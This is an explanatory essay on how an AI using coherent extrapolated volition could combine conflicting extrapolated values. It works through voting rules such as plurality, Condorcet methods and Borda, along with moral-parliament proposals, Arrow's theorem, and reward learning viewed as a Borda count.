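# How to combine conflicting results of value extrapolation: voting rules, moral parliaments and bargaining

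## What is being combined, and why do the results differ?

In value extrapolation, designers give a very capable AI system a procedure for working out its goal instead of writing the goal down in advance. The AI models what a person, or humanity as a whole, would value after learning more and reflecting for longer, and then acts on the result. Moral philosophers have long defined a person's good in a similar way, as what a better-informed version of that person would want. The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, usually shortened to CEV.

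Reflection may not always lead to the same values. Modeling the same person twice, with the arguments in a different order, may produce two different sets of values. Since the AI has only one world to act in, it needs a rule for turning many results into one choice. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other ways to combine preferences, offers many such rules, as does the philosophy of moral uncertainty, which studies how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. But the rules give different results, and somebody has to pick one. Extrapolation was meant to keep the designers from imposing their own values, so it matters how much the choice of rule reintroduces those values.

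### What a run takes in and gives out

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but leave him without the diamond. Fred's "volition" is what he would ask for if he knew what the boxes held, which anyone can work out in this case. But Fred is also a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, so working out what he would want an AI to do with the world means extrapolating very far from the man he is now.

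An extrapolation run is one pass of a procedure that tries to cover this distance. It starts from a model of Fred's mind, which could be a complete readout of his brain or something much rougher, and from whatever the AI knows that Fred does not. The procedure then changes the model. Yudkowsky describes an ideal that the AI would approximate: add new knowledge to the mind, let it sit and think for a year, and look at its opinions after fifty years of growing up. The procedure also takes into account Fred's wish to be a better person. If he wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified by that desire once the hatred had faded, the procedure removes the desire. The model should also include other people, because Fred's values would not mature in isolation.

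An extrapolation run ends in a set of values, called its endpoint. To be combined, endpoints must be expressed as rankings of the options or as scores for them. An option is anything the AI could choose, such as a policy or a goal for its successor. No one can carry out such a run on a real person today, so claims about how much endpoints would differ rest on argument rather than measurement.

Philosophers call the older construction an ideal-advisor theory. Norlin (1995) summarizes it as the view that what is good for me is roughly what my fully informed self would have me pursue. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson compared these theories with CEV in a LessWrong post. They trace the idea from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 through John Rawls to Peter Railton in 1986. They also explain why the informed self has to advise the actual person rather than replace her. A person who wants to see a film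 has a reason to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and has no desire to look it up.

Most ideal-advisor theorists want to say what a person's good consists in, so they need an answer for every case. CEV is a method for finding out, with reasonable accuracy, what people value, so it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

### Why runs diverge

Yudkowsky expected divergence from the start and called it "spread". For example, a person might have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, rather than predictably wanting one, because the outcome depends on things that are random or too hard to compute. He distinguishes spread from "muddle", which is self-contradiction, such as refusing the banana if you got it and complaining if you didn't. He also distinguishes it from "distance", which is how hard it would be to explain the endpoint to the person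 as she is now. Fred's case has a lot of spread because he would need years of education before he could write an AI, and he would probably write different ones in different possible futures.

The simplest reason results differ is that extrapolation can start from different times in a person's life. A woman cares about different things at twenty and at fifty. If the same procedure is used to improve a model of her at each age, the two models start from different commitments and may keep some of them, so the choice of starting time partly determines the result.

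The order of arguments matters whenever accepting one argument changes how a person judges the next. Suppose the person whose values are being extrapolated first hears a case for counting people not yet born equally with people now alive, and accepts it. When she later hears that we owe most to the people we live among, she dismisses it as bias. In another run, she hears the same facts and arguments, but with these two in reverse order. By the time she hears the case for the unborn, she already firmly believes that she owes most to the people she lives among, and the case seems to her a clever abstraction.

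Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later wiki account of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives a smaller example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could help by teaching her about circular preferences and seeing what she then asks for. But her answer might vary wildly with how the teacher explains the concept. In that case, it would be better to use something cruder, such as which topping she would pick if offered all three at once.

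Experience can have the same effect as argument and is harder to undo. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, criticized the ideal-advisor approach partly for this reason. According to Muehlhauser and Williamson's summary, he held that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to try another without bias. Someone who has spent forty years in a monastery may be poorly prepared to judge forty years in business, and vice versa. Sobel considered whether an advisor could live the lives one after another, with amnesia in between, and recover all the memories at the end. He doubted that the advisor would then judge well or even stay sane.

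A person's view of who she wants to become can widen or narrow the spread of possible results. It can widen the spread because uncertainty about this one question affects many others. It can also narrow the spread, as in Yudkowsky's example of someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City who might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. The results also depend on the settings of the procedure, such as how far to extrapolate and in which order to apply the improvements. Yudkowsky allows that different satisfactory starting definitions could lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He was content with that, provided people ended up somewhere good to live.

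He also gave reasons to expect less conflict among endpoints than among present opinions. Some disputes come from mistakes about facts and some from poor thinking, and both should shrink. Opposing hatreds cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. This argument is plausible but rests on intuition. It also gives no reason to expect agreement between two people, or two versions of one person, who agree on the facts but weigh them differently.

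### Too many voices

Sobel's "too many voices" objection uses this divergence to argue against the whole approach. A person's way of evaluating things changes over her life, so she has an ideal advisor for each moment, and their advice may conflict. Muehlhauser and Williamson consider three replies. One could listen to a single advisor, say the one for moment 387, but there is no reason to choose that moment over the others. One could insist that all the advisors agree, but that substantial claim would need its own defence. Or one could combine their views, but then one has to say how large a gain by one advisor's standards makes up for a given loss by another's.

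Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the hope behind the approach as a "birds-eye point of view", a single standpoint that takes in every point of view a person would have in living her different possible lives. She mentions Allan Gibbard's defence of an old idea that undermines this hope, namely that comparing utility is as much of a problem within one person as between persons. If that is right, considering a single individual instead of humanity does not remove the problem of combining.

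Muehlhauser and Williamson accept the many voices and propose to let them deliberate. The AI simulates many versions of a person, from various starting times and along different paths of development. It appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote on choices and trade with each other. This follows the moral parliament that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested for people who are unsure between moral theories. In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky wrote that Sobel's problem had been on his list since 2004, when he proposed to evaluate a spread of possibilities. He was willing to point to Bostrom's parliament as "the best model yet offered". It appealed to him because it sounded like something one could compute, but he did not consider it the ultimate theory of ethics.

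This is a fair reply to Sobel, since having many advisors is no longer a problem once they have a way to reach a decision. But the difficulty moves to choosing the members and the procedure. Muehlhauser and Williamson themselves worry that if most of the lives a person could lead would drive her insane, appointing versions of her at random might leave the vote to insane ones. "Vote and trade" also covers many procedures, and the same members can reach different decisions under different ones.

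### Would better advisors agree?

One might hope that perfect idealisation would remove the disagreement. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) examines that hope for a community of advisors who are all rational, well informed and impartial, and whose preferences determine what is morally better. The philosopher Michael Smith had argued that such advisors must agree. On his view, part of justifying a desire rationally is that other people could see the justification too. So if two advisors share all their information and still disagree, neither can regard her own preference as justifiable to the other.

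Adler replies that the argument works only if a justification may not mention the person who gives it. He imagines Sarah, who sets aside her own position in society and favours much higher income taxes for the sake of equality, even if they substantially reduce overall well-being. Her reason is that equality fits her deepest values, which she and her parents have always held. Her view is coherent, so if rationality is a matter of consistency, as much of economics and decision theory assumes, she is rational. So is an equally informed advisor who prefers greater overall well-being. Adler grants that one can reasonably hold a richer view of rationality on which Smith is right, but one can also reasonably reject it.

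He does not expect ideal advisors to disagree about everything. It is hard to believe that any of them would prefer the torture of more babies to the torture of fewer, but much easier to believe that they would differ over whether a non-fatal injury, a substantial loss of liberty or a period of pain is worst. Similarly, the results of different extrapolation runs will probably agree on what would be a catastrophe but continue to differ on how to trade one good against another.

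### Leaving the matter alone

When volitions diverge, the original proposal has the AI leave options open and wait for people to decide. Yudkowsky insists that nobody should force the volitions to cohere, and he accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing coherent. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess. He also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. In the example on Arbital, people disagree about pizza toppings but agree that they do not want a runaway machine to turn them into paperclips, so the AI stops the machine and does not intervene in the choice of toppings.

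Yudkowsky's 2004 essay leaves open how much agreement is enough and which aggregation rule to use. He says that coherence is not a simple majority vote, and that a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one of 60 percent. A rule should therefore consider the strength and clarity of preferences as well as how many people hold them, but he gives no formula for doing so. He later demotes these ideas to features that a future system might adopt, because a compromise built in at the start could be almost impossible to remove.

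Abstaining works for pizza because each person can have a different topping and waiting does little harm. It fails when everyone has to live with the same outcome, or when waiting is itself one of the contested answers. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that gives each individual whatever that individual's own volition calls for. A six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become a human adult, so the AI could steer infants away from ever growing up, which would appall most parents. Requiring infants to grow up would override their own volition. Extrapolated people might disagree about which is right, and the AI has no neutral option.

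Arbital gives a more everyday example, in which two people want juice and you can bring only one kind. You look for a kind they both like. If there is none, you look for one that one person likes and the other is lukewarm about, and "flip a coin or something" to decide who wins. Even the coin flip is an aggregation rule, meaning a function that takes the endpoints and their weights and returns a choice, a ranking or a lottery.

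### Witnesses or claimants

An endpoint's weight is its share of influence. Where that weight should come from depends on what an endpoint is, which can be understood in two quite different ways.

On the evidence reading, there is one right answer about either what Fred would value on reflection or what is morally better, and each endpoint is a fallible measurement of it. A run that passed through a bout of madness deserves less weight, and two runs with the same flaw count for little more than one. If 80 of 100 sound, independent runs agree, the other 20 are probably mistaken, and setting them aside doesn't wrong anyone.

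On the claims reading, the endpoints stand for parties, each entitled to part of the influence. The 20 keep their claim even though the 80 outnumber them. A compromise can be a good outcome here even if no party thinks it correct. If the endpoints are measurements, however, the midpoint isn't a good answer just because it lies between them. For example, if half the witnesses saw a car turn left and half saw it turn right, their testimony gives no reason to think it went straight.

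Adler gives every advisor equal weight because, on the theory he examines, the advisors' preferences make up the moral facts. If the preferences were only evidence of those facts, he notes, some advisors might have special expertise and equal weights would be unwarranted. Similarly, unanimity settles the question only if the preferences make up the moral facts, because if they are just evidence, all the advisors could be wrong.

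CEV contains both readings. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99 percent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 percent of the population agreeing on some proposition. The 99 percent describes the quality of the model, while the 78 to 82 percent describes people, who alone have a claim to be heard. Muehlhauser and Williamson defend their parliament as a way of learning what a person values, which is the evidence reading, but its members trade, as claimants do. Witnesses who trade testimony do not help a court find out what happened. Trade may be a good way to register how much each version of the person cares about each question, but that would need an argument. The claims reading is not absurd within a single life either, since the woman at fifty has to live with what the woman at twenty decided.

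### Rankings and scores

Rules also differ in the information they need. A ranking such as A above B above C does not show whether B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C.

Scores on separate scales supply the missing distances, but only within one endpoint. Say an endpoint scores A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0. A standard way to give these numbers a meaning is through gambles: by the values of that endpoint, B for certain is exactly as good as a 60 percent chance of A with a 40 percent chance of C. The information lies in the ratio

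(B − C) / (A − C) = (6 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.6.

Multiplying the scores 10, 6 and 0 by 3 and adding 20 gives 50, 38 and 20. The middle score is still 0.6 of the way from the lowest to the highest (18/30), so the new numbers express the same values, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit express the same temperatures. A 10 from one endpoint therefore can't be compared with a 6 from another, because choosing a different scale would change either number.

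Scores on a common scale do permit the comparison, and can show, for instance, that moving from C to A matters twice as much at one endpoint as at another. Such scores would make many rules easy to apply, but it is far from clear that they exist. Adler points out that people readily compare gains in well-being. They say, for example, that Ron should spend his money on treating his chronic headaches rather than on a bigger television, because the treatment would make a larger difference to his life. But nobody says that Ron should give to Oxfam rather than Greenpeace because it would make a bigger difference to his moral satisfaction. Adler suspects that moral preferences consist only of a ranking. His doubt may apply less to extrapolated volitions, which include what people want for themselves. But Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that it is unclear how to compare even the numbers that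 one person assigns at different times.

### Three options and three groups of runs

A small case is enough to make the rules come apart. An AI controls a large research laboratory that can pursue one programme over the next ten years. The programmes all need the same machines, so the AI cannot divide the laboratory between them, and leaving it idle would help no one. The options are:

- A: treatments that lengthen the lives of people now alive
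- B: vaccines and other defences against epidemics
- C: safeguards against dangers to people who will live centuries from now

The designers carry out 100 extrapolation runs, varying the starting time and the order of the arguments. The runs fall into three groups by endpoint. Group 1 (45 runs) gives the most weight to people now alive and ranks the options A, B, C. Group 2 (35 runs) gives the most weight to the distant future and ranks them C, B, A. Group 3 (20 runs) gives the most weight to preventing epidemics and ranks them B, C, A.

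The scores come in two versions. In the "close second" version, the vaccines would arrive soon and keep protecting later generations, so groups 1 and 2 both give B a 6. In the "distant second" version, they would come too late for most people now alive and do little against far-off dangers, so both groups give B a 1. Group 3 gives the same scores in both versions.

| Endpoint | Weight | Ranking | Score for A | Score for B, close second | Score for B, distant second | Score for C |
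|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 45% | A, B, C | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 35% | C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Group 3 | 20% | B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

The rankings are the same in both versions. Each group's scores run from 0 to 10 only by convention, so they don't show whether group 1 has as much at stake between A and C as group 2 has. The weights are also less reliable than they look, because they count runs, and the designers chose where the runs would start. If more runs had started in old age, or if the case for future people had always come first, the 45 and the 35 might have been reversed.

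## What do rules that use only rankings choose?

Suppose the weights of 45, 35 and 20 percent are given, and the AI knows only how each group of runs ranks the three programmes. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, describes a similar problem for a single person who is unsure what her future preferences will be. She knows how likely each possible ranking is, but nothing about how strongly she will hold it. Nehring lists moral uncertainty as one application, and he treats combining the rankings as a question of rational choice rather than ethics or political philosophy.

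### Three rules on the laboratory example

Plurality gives each endpoint's whole weight to the option it ranks first. A gets 45 percent, C gets 35 and B gets 20, so the laboratory works on lengthening lives. It ignores everything below first place, so it makes no difference that the other 55 percent of runs rank A last.

Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time. B beats A by 55 to 45 because groups 2 and 3 rank it higher, and beats C by 65 to 35 because groups 1 and 3 do. An option that beats every other option is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet. A, the plurality winner, loses to both B and C, each time by 55 to 45.

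Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda defended a different rule. Each endpoint gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower, and the points count in proportion to the endpoint's weight. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0:

- A: 0.45 × 2 = 0.90
- B: 0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 1.20
- C: 0.35 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.90

B wins, and A and C tie. Adding up an option's shares in its pairwise contests gives the same totals. For example, B's total is 0.55 + 0.65 = 1.20. Borda therefore uses the same contests as pairwise majority, but also counts how large each win or loss is.

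This can make the two rules choose different winners. If 60 runs ranked the options A, B, C and 40 ranked them B, C, A, then A would beat both rivals 60 to 40. Borda would still choose B, with 1.40 points per run to A's 1.20, because no run ranks B last. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, compare this to a tennis tournament in which one player beats everyone, but always in a tiebreak, while another loses to her by two points and beats everyone else in straight sets. They find it unclear which of the two should win.

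Each of the three rules gives the same answer in the close-second and distant-second versions, although in the distant-second version, runs with 80 percent of the weight place B only slightly above their worst option.

Rules that use only rankings can miss an agreement between groups. Suppose we drop group 3 and give groups 1 and 2 equal weight. Every pairwise contest is now a tie, and every option has a Borda total of 1. But the AI could also toss a coin between A and C, which is worth 5 to each group. Both groups prefer B to the coin toss in the close-second version, where B is worth 6 to each, and prefer the coin toss in the distant-second version, where B is worth 1. We can see that they agree without comparing their scales. If the coin toss were listed as a fourth option, Borda would choose whichever of the two both groups prefer, but the result would then depend on which gambles the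 designers thought to list.

### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose that group 3 and the original weights are restored, but group 2 comes to believe that people who expect to live for centuries will take better care of the distant future. It still ranks C first, but puts A second and B last. A then beats B 80 to 20, B beats C 65 to 35, and C beats A 55 to 45. Whichever programme the AI picks, a majority of runs ranks another one higher, so there is no Condorcet winner.

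Condorcet discovered that majorities can form such a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the simplest case, in which three equal groups rank the options x > y > z, y > z > x, and z > x > y. Each option then loses to another by two to one.

The Simpson–Kramer method resolves the cycle by picking the option whose worst defeat is smallest. In the laboratory, A's worst defeat is by 10 percentage points, C's by 30 and B's by 60, so the method picks A. Borda also picks A, with a score of 1.25 against 0.90 for C and 0.85 for B.

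Another way to resolve the cycle is to choose at random, with set probabilities. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the "maximal lottery", a set of probabilities that no other option or lottery beats on average in majority contests. For this cycle it gives A 30 percent, B 10 percent and C 60 percent. Against A, for example, the lottery gains an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6 points from drawing C and loses an average of 0.1 × 60 = 6 from drawing B, so it breaks even. C is the most likely result because it beats A, and the only option that beats C is B, which loses heavily to A. So even methods that take account of the size of majorities can favour different options.

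Borda always produces a ranking without cycles, but it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem. A and C were tied on 0.90 before group 2's ranking changed. A is now 0.35 ahead, even though every run still ranks A and C in the same order as before.

### The case for Borda under moral uncertainty

The most developed argument for using Borda outside elections comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, who first published it in 2016. He considers someone who divides her credence between moral theories that only rank options. Kant's ethics may be an example. It treats murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help, but it seems to make no sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger. Such theories have no scores to multiply by her credence in them. MacAskill proposes treating each theory as a voter weighted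 by her credence in it, and the same method works for endpoints.

The simplest alternatives are to follow the theory with the highest credence or to choose the option most likely to be best. These can give different results. If groups 2 and 3 both ranked C first, following the heaviest endpoint would still select A, which group 1 favours, but C would be the option most likely to be best, with 55 percent of the first places. Choosing the option most likely to be best is plurality voting. The philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *Vive la Différence?* that it largely ignores how far an option falls short of the best, even when a theory supplies that information.

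MacAskill and colleagues reject both alternatives with the case of a judge who is confident that a murder suspect is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and kill several people. A retrial would free him later, with much less risk of a riot. She has 35 percent credence in a theory that ranks the verdicts, from best to worst, as guilty, retrial, innocent, 34 percent in one that ranks them retrial, innocent, guilty, and 31 percent in one that ranks them innocent, retrial, guilty. Under both rules, she should convict. But a retrial is almost as likely to be the best option, and she is certain that it is at least second best. Borda chooses the retrial, which scores 134 points, compared with 96 for acquittal and 70 for conviction.

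Pairwise majority also chooses the retrial, so this case does not favour Borda over Condorcet methods, which always choose the Condorcet winner if there is one. MacAskill objects that these methods violate a condition he calls Updating Consistency. If a theory prefers one option to another and the combined ranking agrees, then raising the credence in that theory, and lowering the others in proportion, must not reverse the combined ranking of the two. In the interview *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, he calls this violation his key reason for preferring Borda.

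*Moral Uncertainty* illustrates the problem using the example of a commander who must take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (P), bomb an ammunition factory (Q), go in moderately armed (R) or go in heavily armed (S). Her five moral theories can stand for the endpoints of 16 runs. The designers then do four more runs, which all end at endpoint 5.

| Endpoint | Ranking | Runs before | Runs after |
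|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, Q, R, S | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | S, P, Q, R | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | S, P, R, Q | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Q, R, S, P | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | R, S, Q, P | 1 | 5 |

The next table gives each option's worst pairwise defeat, in runs, and its Borda points.

| Option | Worst defeat before | Worst defeat after | Borda before | Borda after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 (to S) | 10 (to S) | 27 | 27 |
| Q | 6 (to P) | 2 (to P and to S) | 26 | 30 |
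| R | 8 (to Q) | 4 (to Q) | 19 | 31 |
| S | 4 (to R) | 8 (to R) | 24 | 32 |

The Simpson–Kramer method picks S before the new runs and Q after them. Endpoint 5 ranks S above Q, so four more runs in its favour have made the outcome worse by its own standard. Borda's choice moves from P, which endpoint 5 ranks last, to S, which it ranks second. Under Borda, each new run gives S two points and Q one, so the new runs can only raise S relative to Q.

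The economist Hervé Moulin proved that every Condorcet method has some case like this. The result is more troubling for value extrapolation than for elections, because the voters in an election are usually fixed, while designers can always add more runs. It would be strange if further support for an endpoint counted against it. But the winner can get worse in this way only if the majorities form a cycle before or after the new runs are added. If S beat every rival before, it would still beat Q afterwards, because the new runs rank S above Q, so Q could not beat every rival. The objection therefore matters less if endpoints rarely produce cycles, but nobody knows how often they do.

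Borda, plurality and other rules that award fixed points for each place in a ranking all satisfy Updating Consistency. MacAskill and colleagues also require that a higher place always earn more points than a lower one, which excludes plurality. They then add Cancellation, which requires all the options to tie if every pairwise contest is a tie. A theorem by the mathematician H. P. Young shows that Borda is the only points rule that satisfies Cancellation.

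Cancellation is open to question. With half the weight on A, B, C and half on C, B, A, one might favour B because neither side considers it the worst option. MacAskill and colleagues reply that favouring the safe option is a form of risk aversion, and that their general approach is neutral about risk. But both sides could consider B better than a coin toss between A and C, or both could consider it worse, and in such a case a tie reflects missing information. MacAskill and colleagues accept a version of this point, since they consider it a mistake to discard scores and use Borda when theories provide scores. Their argument therefore supports Borda for endpoints that are only rankings, and extrapolation runs may well produce more than rankings.

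### Does Borda invent the missing scores?

Borda's 2, 1 and 0 points treat the gap between first and second place as equal to the gap between second and last, and as the same size at every endpoint. An endpoint that contains only a ranking supports neither assumption. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, objects on these grounds that Borda is arbitrary unless "hidden" scores underlie the rankings.

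The laboratory shows how much depends on the spacing. Give first place 10 points, last place 0 and second place *x* points. Weighted by the size of the groups, the totals are:

- A: 0.45 × 10 = 4.5
- B: 0.20 × 10 + 0.80*x* = 2 + 0.8*x*
- C: 0.35 × 10 + 0.20*x* = 3.5 + 0.2*x*

B beats A only if *x* is above 3.125, so B wins under Borda, which sets *x* at 5, but A would win if *x* were 1. Every value between 0 and 10 satisfies Updating Consistency and gives more points for a higher place, so only Cancellation requires *x* to be 5.

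Borda needs no scores, because it can be calculated by adding up how much of the weight favours each option over each of the others. But this sum treats every contest as equally important. B's margin over A counts as much as its margin over C, even if one of those choices is momentous and the other trivial, because rankings don't show which choices matter more. Listing several near-identical versions of one option also adds contests and can change the winner, a weakness that MacAskill tried to fix.

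In 2019 Tarsney instead proposed a Condorcet method, the uncovered set of the political scientist Richard McKelvey. If no contest is tied, option A covers option B when A beats B and every option that B beats. The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers. It depends only on which option wins each contest, so it needs neither points nor margins.

In the original laboratory example, B beats A and C, and C beats A. B therefore covers both A and C, and the uncovered set contains only B. Whenever there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only uncovered option. In the cycle, A beats B, but B beats C and A does not, so A does not cover B. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs, so the uncovered set contains all three options.

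Tarsney holds that the uncovered set mostly avoids MacAskill's objection to Condorcet methods. It does well in the commander's case, where the four new runs replace Q in the set with R, the option endpoint 5 ranks first. Before those runs, Q covers R, and the uncovered set is P, Q and S. Afterwards, P covers Q, and the set is P, R and S.

The drawback is that the AI may still be left without a single choice. When the laboratory's majorities form a cycle, the uncovered set treats A's 80 to 20 win over B the same as C's 55 to 45 win over A, and eliminates none of the programmes. This may be all that the endpoints justify if they contain only rankings. But the laboratory can run only one programme, so the designers need a further rule to choose among the uncovered options.

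### Reward learning as a Borda count

Developers of language models already combine conflicting rankings on a large scale, often without describing it as voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called annotators compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. The developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a score, to these comparisons, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The usual formula for the probability that an annotator prefers response *a* to response *b*, given scores *r*, is the Bradley–Terry model:

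P(*a* over *b*) = e^*r*(*a*) / (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*))

The formula treats disagreement as noise around one shared set of scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the case where annotators have different preferences and the model does not know who made which comparison. They proved that the fitted scores then rank responses by Borda count, the average probability that an annotator prefers a response to the others. The best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average win rate, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count.

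Suppose the laboratory's endpoints act as the annotators and supply unlimited comparisons in proportion to their weights, with every pair equally common. The fitted score of B is then about 0.41 higher than the equal scores of A and C, so the model predicts that B beats each of them 60 percent of the time. The true figures are 55 and 65 percent. The model gets B's average right but misses the difference between the two contests.

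Rules that use only rankings also ignore how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most users come from wealthier families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. The minority needs the information badly, but a reward model trained on users' comparisons of answers learns to favour leaving it out. They also proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank the options correctly by average benefit.

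They tested the theory on artificial data, where the learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than average benefit. They then trained reward models on real comparisons, half based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons and 52.4 percent for one trained only on helpfulness. Merging two standards into one score therefore has practical consequences, though this experiment tests the Borda result less directly than the one on artificial data.

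In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics back to Ernst Zermelo and explain that the theorem is idealised. It assumes that developers know how annotators would judge every pair, and that each response can have any score independently of the others. Real reward models use the same parameters to score all responses. As a result, a model can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the other, which a true Borda count never does. Many developers also replace the annotators' judgments on each pair with the majority's verdict before training. That produces the Copeland rule, which counts only how many contests an option wins. In the laboratory, B wins two contests, C one and A none, so C and A no longer tie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has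 a vast range of possible responses and itself changes as developers collect comparisons.

None of this is evidence that Borda is the right way to combine endpoints. Developers did not choose the Bradley–Terry formula by comparing voting rules, and the annotators report their present preferences, not the results of long reflection. But the theorem would apply if designers trained a single reward model on comparisons from many extrapolation runs, as they might. They would then be using something close to Borda, whether or not they meant to. They would also influence the result by deciding which options the runs compared, and how often.

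## Does Arrow's theorem rule out a fair rule?

Plurality, pairwise majority and Borda all give bad results in some cases. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based on rankings can meet a short list of conditions that each seem reasonable on their own.

Treat each extrapolation run as a voter. Suppose that there are at least two runs but finitely many, and at least three options. Arrow's conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, are:

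- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Ordering: the combined ranking compares every pair of options, possibly as a tie, and is transitive. If it places X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it places X at least as high as Z.
- Pareto: if every run ranks X above Y, so does the combined ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the combined ranking orders X and Y depends only on how each run orders X and Y.
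- No dictator: there is no run whose preferences always prevail, whatever the other runs contain.

No rule meets all five of Arrow's conditions, but rules that meet four are easy to find. Pairwise majority fails only the ordering condition, because it can produce cycles, and the Borda count fails only independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### Why the conditions conflict

One way to prove the theorem is to track which groups of runs are decisive. A group is decisive for X over Y if the combined ranking puts X above Y whenever every run in the group ranks X above Y and every other run ranks Y above X. By the Pareto condition, the group of all runs is decisive for every pair.

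A group that is decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. Suppose a group is decisive for A over B. Let its members rank A first, B second and C third, and let every other run put B first, with A and C below it in either order. The combined ranking puts A above B because the group is decisive, and B above C because every run agrees. It therefore puts A above C by transitivity, although only the group's members had to rank them that way. Independence means that B's position cannot affect how the combined ranking orders A and C. The combined ranking therefore puts A above C whenever all the group's members do, however the other runs rank them. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

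A decisive group of two or more runs also contains a smaller decisive group. Split it into two parts and consider these rankings:

- first part: A, B, C
- second part: B, C, A
- all other runs: C, A, B

Both parts rank B above C, so the combined ranking does too. If the combined ranking also places A above C, the first part is decisive alone, because all the other runs rank C above A. Otherwise, A is no higher than C, so B is above A. Only the second part ranks B above A, so it is decisive alone. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive run, which is a dictator.

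The three rankings in this step form the cycle that prevents majority voting from producing a consistent ranking. The proof shows that counting majorities does not cause this difficulty.

### What the conditions mean for endpoints

When the voters are versions of one person, a dictator is a single version whose preferences always decide the outcome, such as the one extrapolated from age fifty. Some ideal-advisor theories accept such a dictator, because on these theories a person should follow one fully informed self. A dictator is unfair to the other versions if endpoints are treated as claimants. If they are treated as evidence, following one very reliable run might be reasonable, but Arrow's dictator keeps control even if its run ends in madness.

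The Pareto condition is the hardest to give up, although people can agree because they are mistaken. Two men may both prefer a duel to no duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Extrapolation should remove much of this mistaken agreement, since both men would learn their true odds.

Requiring universal domain can be reasonable even though the AI will face only one set of endpoints, because designers who choose the rule before the runs finish may not know which rankings it will have to combine. If they choose it afterwards, they can pick whichever rule gives the result they want. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss a similar objection to universal domain by the philosopher Susan Hurley. She argued that a standard such as equality cannot change its ranking of given states of affairs, so a rule for combining standards need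 not handle rankings they would never give. Hedden and Nebel reply, as Arrow did, that we may not know the rankings in advance.

### Giving up independence

Independence limits the influence of whoever writes the list of options. In the original laboratory example, Borda chooses B. Now add option D, research into suspended animation for dying patients. Group 1 ranks D second, just below A, and the other two groups rank it last. No run has changed its ranking of A, B and C, and every run ranks D below A. With four options, first place earns 3 points, and the totals are:

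- A: 0.45 × 3 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 1.90
- B: 0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 = 1.75
- C: 0.35 × 3 + 0.20 × 2 = 1.45
- D: 0.45 × 2 = 0.90

A now wins. Designers who wanted A could make it win by adding an option that no run ranks first. This wouldn't work under pairwise majority, because B still beats every other option.

The economist Eric Maskin has proposed a weaker condition. It lets the combined order of two options also depend on how many options each voter ranks between them, as a sign of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) reports that Maskin used this condition to single out Borda. But the sign can be unreliable. Option D comes between A and B in group 1's ranking, yet group 1 prefers A to B no more strongly than before.

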